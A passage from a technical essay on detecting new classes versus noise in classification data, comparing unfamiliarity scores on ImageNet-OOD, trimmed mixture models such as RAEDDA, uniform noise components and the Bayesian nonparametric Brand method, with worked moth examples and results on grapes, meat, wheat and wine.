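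Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, took the 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet photograph collection as known and picked new classes from the larger collection it was drawn from, so that both came from the same source. They dropped classes that overlapped with known ones, as "frozen dessert" does with "ice cream", and classes that people can hardly tell apart, such as violas and violins. After 26 hours of checking by hand, they had 31,807 images from 637 new classes.

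They then ran nine detectors (OpenMax was not among them) on 13 convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. In one test, the detectors had to separate the new classes from ordinary photographs of known classes. In three others, the known-class images were corrupted photographs, artistic renditions or sketches. The figures below, for four of the detectors, give the percentage chance that a random new-class image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random known-class image. Random guessing would give 50.

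| Score | New classes against ordinary photographs | Against corrupted photographs | Against renditions | Against sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 79.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.8 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.3 | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

The best of the nine detectors beat the maximum probability by less than one point at telling new objects from known ones in ordinary photographs. When the known objects appeared in changed images, most results were worse than chance. The nearest-neighbour score rated a sketch of a known object as more unfamiliar than a photograph of a new one about three times in four. The corrupted photographs are the closest match to the broken wing, since a sketch isn't a faulty measurement, and even the best score was barely better than chance on them.

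To check whether detectors flag changed images only because they look less like the training photographs than new classes do, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared renditions with new-class images at similar distances from their nearest training photograph, as measured by a separately trained network. Energy and two other recent detectors still flagged the renditions more readily. They also tested the effect of zooming in on one ostrich photograph. Three recent detectors, including energy, scored the original as more familiar than 99 percent of the new-class images. After the zoom, the figure fell to 84 percent for energy and about 61 percent for the other two, although the classifier still classified the image as an ostrich with 98 percent confidence.

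The oddest result comes from networks with random weights, which had learned no classes. Detectors on such networks should perform at chance, and they did on the new classes. But they consistently rated blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. Some of the response to image quality therefore comes from the network's design and the score rather than from anything the network has learned.

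*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) found that in some popular test sets of supposedly unfamiliar images, more than half the images contained an object from a known class, so a detector that correctly accepted them lost points. Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO, with 64 new classes. They paired it with 17 "unit tests", sets of synthetic images, and reported the results separately. This helps because a good average can hide the fact that a detector flags unfamiliar animals but accepts a meaningless pattern. Li and colleagues report a similar failure with photographs of striped textures. Scores based on the logits separated these from ImageNet's known classes about as well as random guessing, even though the photographs show surfaces and not objects.

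More recent work mostly agrees with these findings, with one partial exception. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compared changed or difficult images of known classes with unaltered images of new ones. Fourteen other detectors, including energy, scored between 49.8 and 69.0 on the scale used above, while the paper's own method, CoOD, scored about 80. The paper suggests that CoOD does better because it checks whether an object's components fit together, which depends less on the image's appearance. However, at the usual threshold, CoOD still accepted 56 percent of the new-class images as known. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in *ImageNet-OOD*, which used a different set of known-class images.

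Researchers also disagree about what a detector should do with a changed image. *COOkeD* says that it should accept a changed image of a known class, since the classifier ought to recognise the object anyway. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a test on that basis and notes that the changed images confound the model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) instead tries to flag both new classes and changed images. A review, *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), treats these as two tasks, "novel input detection" for new classes and "anomalous input detection" for changed images. A single score with a single threshold can't do both tasks, because it flags new classes and changed images in the same way.

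### Better features and quality checks

A reasonable objection is that these scores discard too much information. A photograph of the moth whose wing length was mistyped would show a wing of 31.8 mm, and a photograph of the broken one would show the break. With better features or a separate check on each record's quality, one observation might be enough to tell a new class from noise.

Features help only if the network has learned the relevant ones. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required the features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the known classes 53.7 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. To find the limit for larger networks, they trained an "oracle", a simple classifier given labelled examples of both the known and the new classes. No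 real detector has such examples of new classes. They count whatever the oracle can't separate as irreducible error, since the features don't contain the difference. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was more than 5 percent even for DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network trained on internet-scale data.

That small remainder suggests that broad training supplies most of the necessary features. Knowing which ones to use is harder. On four smaller networks, Li and colleagues improved the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average by keeping only the most useful combinations of features. But they needed examples of the new classes to choose those combinations, and a choice that helped with one collection made detection worse on others.

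Training on examples of unfamiliar things has the same limitation. In another experiment, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A related technique, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a varied collection of unfamiliar images. It improved the detection of new classes in most tests, but it cut accuracy on changed images of known classes by more than 10 percent, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to recognise damaged members of those classes.

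All these experiments measure how well features separate new classes from known ones. Separating new classes from noise also requires features that respond to the fault. A quality check can make this distinction where a general unfamiliarity score can't, provided that somebody knows beforehand what the fault looks like. For example, it can flag a wing length of 2.6 mm if no moth in the region could have one, or detect blur in a photograph whatever the subject. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes a step in this direction by using several statistics to identify the kind of change, because different kinds call for different responses. A noisy image, for instance, may need denoising.

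However, a record that fails a quality check can still belong to a new class. The first member of the fourth species could also arrive with a broken wing, and the ecologist would lose it if she discarded every damaged moth. Passing the check rules out only the faults it covers, so if she keeps every undamaged moth that looks strange, she also keeps the malformed moth, whose measurements are accurate.

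A single observation can therefore be enough if it carries evidence that the suspected fault could not have produced. The sea slugs named from one individual each provided such evidence, because their DNA differed from that of their relatives far more than variation within a species would explain. A single wing length does not. A larger catch of moths would help, since it can show roughly what share belongs to no known species even if individual moths remain ambiguous. But more observations would not help if the fault repeats, as when a whole batch of photographs is blurred, because the faulty observations may form a group of their own.

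## Setting noise aside before looking for new classes

A mixture model fitted to the whole test set can separate new classes from noise, which a single unfamiliarity score cannot do. The model adds a component for each new class and handles noise separately. The method that most of this work builds on adds components for new classes but does not handle noise separately.

### AMDA has no place for noise

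Bouveyron (2014), in *Adaptive Mixture Discriminant Analysis for Supervised Learning with Unobserved Classes*, introduced the method known as AMDA. It models each of the $K$ known classes as a Gaussian component and adds $H$ more Gaussian components for new classes. With $\phi_k$ and $\pi_k$ again as the density and share of component $k$, write $x_n$ for a training item with label $l_n$, and $y_m$ for a test item. AMDA looks for the shares, means and covariances that maximise the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the model makes the data:

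$$\ell=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\bigl[\pi_{l_n}\phi_{l_n}(x_n)\bigr]+\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K+H}\pi_k\phi_k(y_m).$$

A training item counts only towards the class on its label. A test item has no label, so the model sums its density over all the components, old and new. To choose $H$, the user fits the model with no new classes, then one, then two, and compares the results using an information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes each extra parameter.

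Every test item has to belong to some component, which is a problem if any items are noise. Suppose a catch of 1,000 moths contains 999 from the three known species and the malformed moth at 44 mm, and every class must have a standard deviation of 1 mm. Giving the malformed moth its own class raises the log-likelihood by about 65. The usual criterion doubles this to 130 and subtracts about 14 for the new mean and share, so it strongly favours adding a fourth species with one member.

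### How RAEDDA trims

Cappozzo and colleagues extended AMDA to deal with this. Their method, RAEDDA (robust and adaptive eigenvalue decomposition discriminant analysis), relies on trimming, which means leaving a fixed fraction of the least plausible observations out of the fit. It maximises

$$\ell_{\text{trim}}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\zeta_n\log\bigl[\pi_{l_n}\phi_{l_n}(x_n)\bigr]+\sum_{m=1}^{M}\xi_m\log\sum_{k=1}^{K+H}\pi_k\phi_k(y_m),$$

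where each $\zeta_n$ and $\xi_m$ is 1 for an item that stays in and 0 for one that the fit ignores. The user sets two trimming levels, $\alpha_l$ for the labelled training data and $\alpha_u$ for the unlabelled test data. With both at zero, the formula is AMDA's again. A trimmed training item is either mislabelled or an outlier, and a trimmed test item is an anomaly. RAEDDA assumes nothing about how noise is distributed, because it never tries to fit it.

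There is a circularity here, since one needs the classes to see which items are implausible, and needs to exclude those items to estimate the classes. RAEDDA starts from rough guesses and improves them. For each known class it fits a Gaussian to a few random training items, discards the least plausible fraction of the training set, refits, and continues until the discards stop changing. It does this from many random starts and keeps the best. Each new class starts from a few random test items. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

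1. **Concentration.** Rank the training items by their density under the class on their label, and the test items by their total density $D(y)=\sum_k\pi_k\phi_k(y)$. Drop the lowest fraction of each.
2. **Expectation.** For every test item still in, calculate the probability that it came from component $k$, which is $\pi_k\phi_k(y)/D(y)$.
3. **Maximisation.** Re-estimate the shares, means and covariances from the items still in, weighting each test item by those probabilities.

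An item dropped in one round can return in the next. Cappozzo and colleagues prove that the trimmed likelihood never falls from round to round. Running the procedure from many starting points still matters, because it can settle on a solution that isn't the best, for instance by fitting a chance pattern among the anomalies.

This is the transductive version, which estimates known and new classes together from all the data. The inductive version first estimates the known classes from the training set alone, then holds their means and covariances fixed while it searches the test set for new classes. It still needs a batch of test data, unlike the detectors, also called "inductive", that test one point at a time. Fop, Mattei and colleagues (2021), in *Unobserved Classes and Extra Variables in High-dimensional Discriminant Analysis*, point out that the inductive version suits data that keep arriving,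 because the user can discard the training set and store only the estimates.

RAEDDA's inductive version also moves the trimmed training items into the test set before searching for new classes. If someone had mislabelled a few specimens of the fourth moth species as the largest one, trimming would remove them from that class, and they could then help establish the new one.

The number of new classes comes from a robust information criterion,

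$$\text{RBIC}=2\,\ell_{\text{trim}}-v\log n^{*},$$

where $n^{*}$ is the number of items left after trimming and $v$ grows with the number of parameters. The highest value wins. Cappozzo and colleagues concede that there is no formal theory behind criteria of this kind yet, and they recommend comparing models only at the same trimming levels.

### A limit on how thin a class can be

Gaussian mixture models have the well-known defect that their likelihood has no maximum, because a component can centre on one moth and keep narrowing. A Gaussian's density at its centre is about 0.4 divided by its standard deviation, so the density there is 400 if the standard deviation is 0.001 mm, and 400,000 if the component is a thousand times narrower. When each moth has several measurements, a component can also reach a very high density by flattening around a few points that happen to lie almost on a line.

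RAEDDA prevents this with a limit on eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of a class's covariance matrix are its variances along the axes of its elliptical cloud. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue in any class and $\lambda_{\min}$ the smallest in any class, the rule is

$$\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}\le c,$$

so the longest axis can be at most $\sqrt{c}$ times the shortest. By default, RAEDDA takes $c$ from the known classes.

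Cappozzo and colleagues drew 300 training and 300 test points from the same three classes and turned trimming off. With the limit $c=10$, RAEDDA correctly found three classes. With $c=10^{10}$, which is practically no limit, it found a spurious fourth class containing two points, and the log-likelihood rose from −2257.3 to −2186.6. The criterion didn't prevent this because that gain counts for 141, while the penalty for the six parameters of an extra class with its own covariance matrix is about 38.

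Trimming is still needed with the limit in place. The lone 44 mm moth got its own class even under the strictest possible limit, which gives every class the same standard deviation.

It also has a drawback, since a real class may be more variable than the known ones. In *tclust*, a guide to a software package for trimmed clustering, Fritz, García-Escudero and Mayo-Iscar (2012) simulate 1,000 points from groups of 360, 540 and 100, the smallest of which is very scattered. The software finds three groups with a loose limit and no trimming, but two groups and some outliers with a tight limit and 5 percent trimming. The researchers consider both results sensible. A setting meant to prevent absurd fits can therefore also affect whether a scattered group is treated as a class or as noise.

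### Results on simulated data, grapes and must

In the main simulations, Cappozzo and colleagues generated three classes with six measurements each and left one class out of the training set. The missing class had 360 members in the test set, or 60 in a harder version. They put as many as 120 outliers in the test set, and as many as 30 outliers and 30 wrong labels in the training set. They repeated every combination 1,000 times.

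AMDA assigned slightly more of the missing class to a new class than RAEDDA did, but it tended to do so by merging the missing class and the outliers into one group. RAEDDA kept the two apart even in the harder version, where the 80 or 120 outliers outnumbered the 60 real members of the missing class. Two standard novelty detectors stopped separating known from new items as soon as the training data contained a little noise.

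These are favourable conditions for trimming. The simulated outliers were spread uniformly, which guaranteed that the noise was scattered, as trimming assumes, and the researchers knew how many outliers there were when they set the trimming levels. In a follow-up with 80 test outliers, Cappozzo and colleagues also tried trimming at half and at 1.5 times the correct level. Trimming too little did far more damage than trimming too much, and produced more false classes. This result may not support erring on the high side when the missing class is small. In this test it had 360 members, so it could easily lose some of them among the 40 surplus discards.

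The first real data set describes the bacteria on 45 grape samples, 15 each from northern Italy, the Italian Alps and northern Spain. Cappozzo and colleagues reduced the counts of 836 kinds of bacteria to two measurements per sample. They trained RAEDDA on 24 Italian samples, two of which were labeled with the wrong region, and tested it on the other 21, including all the Spanish ones. Both versions correctly found one new class and assigned 14 of the 15 Spanish samples to it. Overall accuracy was 86 percent for the transductive version and 90 percent for the inductive one, a difference of one sample. The inductive version detected both wrong labels, while the transductive version detected one.

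In a harder trial, the training set had only 14 samples, all labelled northern Italy, although two came from the Alps. RAEDDA found both regions missing from the training labels. Its transductive version misclassified four of the 31 test samples, and its inductive version misclassified three.

The second data set covers must, or crushed grapes, from 239 lots in California. The missing class was a wine variety called Dolce, and four Dolce samples in the training set were labeled Cabernet Sauvignon. Both versions put all 22 Dolce test samples in a new class, along with three or four samples of other varieties. Most errors were confusions between the two known varieties, Cabernet and Chardonnay.

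In the first grape trial, the trimming level was 10 percent, which removes two of the 24 training samples. For the must, it was 3 percent in training, which removes four of 154. Both times, the number removed is exactly the number of wrong labels the experimenters had planted, which a food inspector wouldn't know. The new classes were also large, with Spanish grapes making up 15 of the 21 test samples in the first trial, so we can learn little from these results about a class with only a few members.

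### Trimming by quota can delete a small class

A trimming level is a quota. At 5 percent, RAEDDA discards 50 of 1,000 test items whether or not 50 are noise.

Suppose the ecologist catches 330 moths of each known species and ten of the fourth, which averages 38 mm and has the usual standard deviation of 1 mm. The data contain no errors. If the model has no component for the fourth species, those ten moths are by far the least plausible in the catch, so they are the first to be set aside as noise.

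The newcomers are set aside even when a component is in exactly the right place. The concentration step ranks test items by $D(y)$, which multiplies each class's density by its share, and the fourth species has a share of only 0.01. A newcomer at exactly 38 mm scores 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.004, while a known moth an unremarkable 2 mm from its species' average scores about 0.018. Only about eight of the 990 known moths score below 0.004. The lowest 50 therefore include all ten newcomers and some 40 ordinary moths, and setting them aside leaves the fourth component with no members.

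If the same catch had also contained 50 badly wrong records, those would have filled the quota and the records from the new class would have been kept. At a fixed level, a small new class is therefore more likely to be discarded when the data are cleaner.

Researchers who work on trimming have long known that it can discard a real group. *A general trimming approach to robust Cluster Analysis* (García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2008) introduced the combination of trimming and eigenvalue limits that RAEDDA uses. It includes a data set in which the most scattered of three real groups holds 10 percent of the points, and searching for two groups with 10 percent trimming discards that group. The most recent demonstration is in *Group recovery after trimming, and level-free flagging, in robust clusterwise regression* (Orujov, 2026), which studies data that follow several straight lines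 at once. In its simulations, generous trimming could remove a group with 20 percent of the data even when there were no outliers.

To choose the trimming level, Fritz and colleagues recommend plotting the trimmed likelihood for several numbers of groups over a range of levels, then picking the lowest level beyond which an extra group no longer improves the fit. This takes judgement, and sometimes the plot doesn't help. *Nonparametric framework for the definition, adaptive detection and probabilistic interpretation of outliers* (2026) found that, for the eruption times of the Old Faithful geyser, the fit improved almost in a straight line as trimming increased, so there was no bend to mark a sensible level. *Regularized trimmed Factorial and Reduced K-means for contaminated high-dimensional data* (2026) reports that recent work chooses the level and the number of clusters jointly. Cappozzo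 and colleagues left the choice of level as an open problem.

Another option is to trim generously and then reinstate whatever the final model fits well. That would bring back the 40 ordinary moths but not the newcomers, because the final model has no class that fits them. Somebody still has to look for a group among the discarded points. Orujov automates this for straight lines with a procedure that searches the discarded points for a line with many points close to it, and restores the line as a group if doing so improves the likelihood enough. The procedure repaired nearly all the failures that involved small or unequal groups, but not those with three or four groups. It also requires at least 3 percent of the data to lie near the line, so a group of ten in 1,000 would be too small.

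Two of RAEDDA's three developers later worked with Denti and colleagues on a method that kept the robust treatment for the training data but used the test-set model to account for everything unfamiliar.

### Giving noise a component of its own

The older alternative to trimming is a uniform noise component. Instead of discarding a fixed number of items, the model includes one component that is equally dense everywhere in the range of the data:

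$$p(y)=\frac{\pi_0}{V}+\sum_{k}\pi_k\phi_k(y).$$

Here $V$ is the volume of the smallest box that contains all the data, and $\pi_0$ is the share of the data that is noise. This share excludes new classes, which get their own components. The model estimates $\pi_0$ from the data, so it doesn't have to label a fixed share of points as noise.

In the example of the ten newcomers, the catch of 1,000 also includes the 2.6 mm record and the 44 mm moth. The range is therefore 41.4 mm, and the noise component has a density of 1/41.4, or 0.024, compared with 0.4 at the centre of a species. Moving the newcomers out of the noise and into their own class improves twice the log-likelihood by about 36. This is more than the penalty of 14 for adding a class, so the model keeps the class that 5 percent trimming deleted.

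Whether this holds depends on the data. In *Robust improper maximum likelihood*, Coretto and Hennig (2014) compared several methods on 24 kinds of simulated data, with 1,000 data sets of each. The figures below are the percentages of points that two of the methods misclassified when uniform noise was spread widely over the clusters.

| Simulated data | Uniform noise component | Trimming fixed at 10 percent |
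|---|---|---|
| 2 clusters, 2 measurements | 1.33 | 12.70 |
| 2 clusters, 20 measurements | 17.36 | 22.94 |
| 3 clusters, 2 measurements | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 3 clusters, 20 measurements | 7.59 | 0.72 |

The 12.70 percent came almost entirely from confusion between overlapping clusters, so it doesn't suggest that trimming missed the noise. The noise component also had an advantage with two measurements, because the simulated noise matched its assumptions exactly. With 20 measurements and two clusters, the model with the noise component usually detected no noise, and one of its "clusters" consisted mainly of noise. AMDA fails in the same way, but the noise component was supposed to prevent this.

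Structured noise also causes problems. When Fritz and colleagues arranged 10 percent of a data set in a spiral, the noise component failed to handle it, even though they had specified the amount of noise in the software. Trimming removed the spiral without requiring a model of it.

The box is also sensitive to gross errors, because its size depends on the most extreme points. If somebody types a wing length as 2,600 instead of 26, the range of wing lengths grows about sixtyfold and the noise density shrinks by the same factor. Turning a few neighbouring anomalies into a class then raises the log-likelihood by about 4 more per moth, which makes false classes easier to justify. Coretto and Hennig replace $1/V$ with a constant that doesn't depend on the box, and tune it so that the remaining clusters look as Gaussian as possible.

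Even with a noise component, the size of a new group still matters. With only the original three newcomers at about 38 mm, adding a separate class raises twice the log-likelihood by about 10, which is less than the penalty of 14, so they stay in the noise component. In this example, a new species needs about five typical members to meet the criterion. Nobody chose that minimum, and it changes with the size of the catch and the amount of noise in it.

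## Cluster size as the deciding criterion

Trimming and noise components both deal with noise while the model is still looking for new classes. Brand, Denti and colleagues' method, identifies noise last. It collects all the unfamiliar observations in one flexible component and divides that component into clusters. It then applies the size rule, treating large clusters as new classes and the members of small ones as anomalies. The user doesn't have to specify beforehand how many new classes to look for or how much of the test set is noise.

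Brand is a Bayesian method. It starts with prior distributions, which describe what is plausible before anyone looks at the test data, and uses that data to update them to posterior distributions. The priors for the known classes come from the training set.

### Stage one: robust estimates of the known classes

The first stage estimates the mean and covariance matrix of each known class. A few wrong labels or bad measurements can severely distort ordinary estimates, so Brand uses the minimum covariance determinant estimator. The user picks a fraction $\eta$ between 0.5 and 1. Among all subsets containing that fraction of a class's training items, the estimator finds the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. This is the most compact subset, because the determinant grows with the volume the points occupy. The estimator uses the subset's mean as the class mean and its covariance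 matrix, scaled up to compensate for the missing extremes, as the class covariance matrix.

With a single measurement, the determinant is the variance. Suppose eight training moths carry the label of the largest species, with wings of 31.0, 31.4, 31.8, 32.0, 32.3, 32.7, 19.8 and 20.1 mm, but the last two actually belong to the smallest species. The ordinary mean and standard deviation are 28.9 mm and 5.5 mm, which match no moth species in the area. With $\eta=0.75$, the estimator keeps the six most tightly packed values. Their mean is 31.9 mm, and the corrected standard deviation is about 1 mm, as expected.

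The method fails if there are more measurements per item than items in the subset, because the determinant of the subset's covariance matrix is then always zero. For such data, Denti and colleagues use a regularized version that blends the covariance matrix with a fixed target matrix.

The second stage uses these estimates as the centres of the priors for the known classes, and two further settings control how tightly the priors concentrate around them. Lower values let the test data correct the estimates, while high values leave them almost unchanged. If both settings go to infinity, the known classes stay fixed, as in the inductive version of RAEDDA.

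### Stage two: a mixture with no fixed number of parts

The second stage fits a mixture model to the test set. With $J$ known classes, the density of a test observation $y$ is

$$p(y)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\pi_j\,\phi(y\mid\mu_j,\Sigma_j)+\pi_0\sum_{h=1}^{\infty}\omega_h\,\phi(y\mid\mu_h^{\text{new}},\Sigma_h^{\text{new}}).$$

The first sum covers the known classes. The second covers everything unfamiliar, and $\pi_0$ is the share of the data that is unfamiliar. The second sum has infinitely many components, even though it might cover only a dozen observations, because this avoids having to choose how many to use. Nearly all of the components stay empty.

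The shares $\omega_h$ have to add up to 1 even though there are infinitely many of them. A construction called stick-breaking produces such shares. Take a stick of length 1 and break off a random fraction $v_1$. That piece is $\omega_1$. Then break a random fraction $v_2$ off the rest to get $\omega_2$, and keep going:

$$\omega_h=v_h\prod_{l<h}(1-v_l),\qquad v_h\sim\text{Beta}(1,\gamma).$$

The Beta distribution here yields a number between 0 and 1 that averages $1/(1+\gamma)$. If the concentration parameter $\gamma$ is 1, the first three shares average 50, 25 and 12.5 percent. If $\gamma$ is 5, they average about 17, 14 and 12 percent, so the stick breaks into many more pieces of similar size. Each piece also gets its own mean and covariance matrix, drawn at random from a broad distribution called the base measure. The resulting random collection of shares and parameters is a draw from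 a Dirichlet process.

The value of $\gamma$ therefore reflects how fragmented the unfamiliar data are expected to be. The prior probability that two unfamiliar observations share a cluster is $1/(1+\gamma)$. For 38 unfamiliar observations, the expected number of clusters is about four if $\gamma$ is 1 and about 11 if it is 5. Denti and colleagues note that this number grows with the logarithm of the sample size, so the number of clusters tends to rise slowly as the test set grows.

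It is easier to see the Dirichlet process at work by adding one observation at a time. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the rule for an observation $x$ when there are already clusters with $N_1, N_2,\dots$ members:

$$P(\text{joins cluster }k)\propto N_k\,p(x\mid\text{members of }k),\qquad P(\text{starts a new cluster})\propto\gamma\,p(x).$$

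Here $p(x\mid\text{members of }k)$ is the predictive density at $x$ given the cluster's existing members, and $p(x)$ is the density under the base measure alone. An observation is more likely to join a cluster if it resembles the cluster's members, and also if the cluster is large. That paper applies the rule to the known classes of an image classifier and labels any image that would start a new cluster an outlier, so it does not separate new classes from noise.

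Brand estimates the spread of each cluster, but applying the rule to the unfamiliar moths is simpler if every cluster has a standard deviation of 1 mm. In this example, $\gamma$ is 1 and the base measure is a bell curve centred on 26 mm with a standard deviation of 10 mm. Once the 37.6 mm newcomer has a cluster, the 38.1 mm newcomer is 13 times as likely to join it as to start another. The odds are then about 31 to 1 that the 38.4 mm newcomer joins the pair. The odds are nearly 6,000 to 1 that the malformed 44 mm moth starts its own cluster, and the mistyped 2.6 mm record also ends up alone.

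Dundar, Qi, Rajwa and colleagues (2012) used a Dirichlet process this way before Brand. They put known and unknown classes under one Dirichlet process prior, so that all of them came from a common base distribution. Brand instead uses tight priors from stage one for the known classes and a nearly flat prior for the unfamiliar clusters.

The model also estimates the unseen share, $\pi_0$, from the test data. The prior for $\pi_0$ is usually small, but hundreds of observations outweigh it. In the catch of 1,000 moths with ten newcomers, one malformed moth and one typing error, the estimate would be about 1.2 percent. Brand has no trimming quota in the test set, so the ten newcomers can form their own cluster.

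### Turning thousands of simulated rounds into one set of clusters

The posterior distribution of this model can't be calculated directly from a formula, so Denti and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a simulation that repeatedly reassigns the observations and redraws the parameters. In the long run, it visits each possible arrangement in proportion to its posterior probability. For their main simulation study they ran 40,000 rounds and discarded the first 20,000, which depend too much on the starting point. A computer can't handle infinitely many components, so each round draws random thresholds that determine how many to consider. They adjusted this step so that every round considers at least one unfamiliar cluster.

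The simplest result is the posterior probability that an observation is unfamiliar, which is the fraction of retained rounds in which the simulation put it in the unfamiliar component. If an observation was there in 19,000 of 20,000 rounds, the probability is 0.95. Like an unfamiliarity score, this probability can't be used to distinguish a new class from noise, since the malformed moth would also have a probability close to 1.

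Identifying the clusters takes more work because their numbers are arbitrary. The newcomers may be cluster 2 in one round and cluster 5 in the next. Brand instead records the fraction of rounds in which each pair of observations was in the same unfamiliar cluster, and these fractions form the co-clustering matrix. In the moth example, the entries for pairs of newcomers would be high, and those pairing the malformed moth with any other moth would be close to 0.

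The last step is to pick one partition, meaning one division of the unfamiliar observations into clusters. Brand looks for the partition that is closest, on average over the posterior, to the true one. It measures closeness by the variation of information,

$$\text{VI}(A,B)=H(A\mid B)+H(B\mid A),$$

where $H(A\mid B)$ is the uncertainty that remains about an observation's cluster in partition $A$ when one already knows its cluster in partition $B$. Suppose the right answer for the five unfamiliar moths is the three newcomers together and the other two alone. Splitting one newcomer from its companions gives a variation of information of 0.55 bits, and putting the malformed moth in a cluster with the typing slip gives 0.40 bits.

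Denti and colleagues decided against an older alternative measure, the Binder loss, because it tends to split clusters rather than merge them and can produce more clusters than necessary. Each unnecessary split makes clusters smaller, and the size rule would discard a real class as noise if it were split into small enough pieces.

### The size rule as first stated

Denti and colleagues treat a cluster as a collection of outlying points if its size is "sufficiently small in comparison to the entire novelty sample size" (the novelty sample is the whole set of unfamiliar observations), and as a new class otherwise. They give no number for "sufficiently small". An earlier passage in the paper requires only that a component fit a small number of points, without comparing that number to anything, so a user could reasonably set either a relative or an absolute cutoff.

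The ten newcomers are 1 percent of the catch of 1,000 moths but 83 percent of the 12 unfamiliar records, so they pass easily when cluster size is compared with the unfamiliar set. The other two clusters have one member each.

"Outlier" has no rigorous definition, so the model can't test for outliers directly, and Denti and colleagues use cluster size instead. This works only if the members of a new class are alike enough to form one cluster, while noise points are different enough to fall into many small ones. Denti and colleagues add that subject experts will always be needed to interpret a cluster that looks like a new class.

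Half of the rule, treating small clusters as outliers, is older than Brand. Shotwell and Slate (2011), in *Bayesian Outlier Detection with Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, treated small and one-member clusters as outliers. They went further than Brand in one respect, by deriving a criterion from the model itself. It uses a Bayes factor to compare how well the data support a partition with outliers and partitions with fewer or none. Savitsky (2016), in *Scalable Approximate Bayesian Inference for Outlier Detection under Informative Sampling*, used clusters with few observations to find errors in government surveys of businesses. PyOD, a software library for outlier detection, includes a method that sorts clusters into small and large using two parameters that the user can set. All three look for outliers, and Brand adds the claim that large unfamiliar clusters are new classes.

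### Beef among the unfamiliar meats

The best illustration of the complete method uses 231 samples of minced and blended meat. An instrument measured how much light each sample absorbed at wavelengths from 400 to 2,498 nanometres, in steps of 2, giving a curve with more than a thousand points. The visible part of the curve shows the meat's colour, and the rest shows its chemical composition.

Denti and colleagues trained Brand on 101 samples of chicken, lamb, pork and turkey. The test set contained 130 samples, including all 32 samples of beef, which was missing from the training set. It also contained four samples that they had altered on purpose:

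- a pork curve shifted along the wavelength axis;
- a pork curve with random noise added;
- a turkey curve with an abnormal spike at one wavelength;
- a pork curve multiplied by a constant, which changed its slope.

Each sample is a curve, so they used a version of Brand for curves. It represents each training curve as a weighted sum of 100 smooth functions called B-splines and applies the robust estimator to the weights. They set $\eta$ to 0.75 and kept the known classes fixed in the second stage.

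Brand put 38 samples in the unfamiliar component: all 32 beef samples, all four altered samples and two ordinary turkey samples. The partition had two clusters.

| Cluster | Beef | Altered samples | Unaltered turkey | Verdict by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 samples | 32 | 1 | 0 | New class |
| 5 samples | 0 | 3 | 2 | Anomalies |

The rule therefore correctly classifies 35 of the 36 samples that were either beef or altered. The exception is an altered sample whose unusual shape put it in the beef cluster, so a food inspector would count it as beef. The two turkey samples belong to a known class, but Denti and colleagues found that their curves were extreme for turkey and argue that it is legitimate to flag them.

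The missing cutoff does not affect the result here, because any minimum size from 6 to 33 gives the same answer. This is largely because beef made up a quarter of the test set, while there were four altered samples. If the test set had contained only five beef samples and they had formed their own cluster, the two clusters would have been the same size, and size could not have been used to distinguish the new class from the anomalies.

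The small cluster also does not quite fit the argument from likeness, which predicts that scattered noise will form several clusters of one. Instead, three altered samples with different faults and two turkey samples with no faults formed one cluster of five. The rule still worked because there was so little noise. With ten times as many altered samples, a mixed cluster like this could have been larger than the beef cluster.

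Brand did less well on the known meats. It classified all 17 lamb samples correctly, 21 of 27 chicken and 20 of 24 unaltered pork, but only 9 of 26 unaltered turkey. It labeled 12 of the turkey samples as chicken because the two meats have nearly the same spectrum. These errors don't affect the size rule, which applies only to the unfamiliar component.

### Wheat and wine

Denti and colleagues used two other real data sets to test whether Brand can find a class missing from the training data. The first contains seven X-ray measurements of the size and shape of each wheat kernel. They trained Brand on 70 kernels of two varieties and tested it on 105, including 35 of a third variety.

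| Brand's classification | First variety | Second variety | Third variety (missing from training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First variety | 30 | 0 | 7 |
| Second variety | 2 | 35 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 3 | 0 | 28 |

Brand identified 80 percent of the kernels from the missing variety as unfamiliar and assigned the rest to the first variety. It also wrongly flagged three kernels of the first variety. Like most data in this field, the test set had no deliberately included anomalies. The reported results group all 31 flagged kernels as "unfamiliar" without showing how they divided into clusters, so the size rule does not affect these results.

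The paper's supplement adds a set of Italian wines with 13 chemical measurements. Brand was trained on Barolo and Grignolino, and Barbera appeared only in the test set. Brand misclassified only three of 112 wines, and the 48 it flagged as unfamiliar were all Barbera. Here too, the results don't go beyond the unfamiliar component.

### A simulated class with ten members, or one

The main simulation study seems suited to testing the size rule, because one of its new classes is tiny. Denti and colleagues generated observations with two measurements from seven Gaussian classes, three known and four new. In one version, the new classes had 90, 100, 100 and 10 members in a test set of 950. In a harder version, they had 49, 50, 50 and 1 in a test set of 1,000. The smallest class, the seventh, was compact, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each measurement, and its centre was about 8.5 units from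 that of the nearest other class. They remark that it could easily pass for an anomaly, which seems the natural label when it has only one member.

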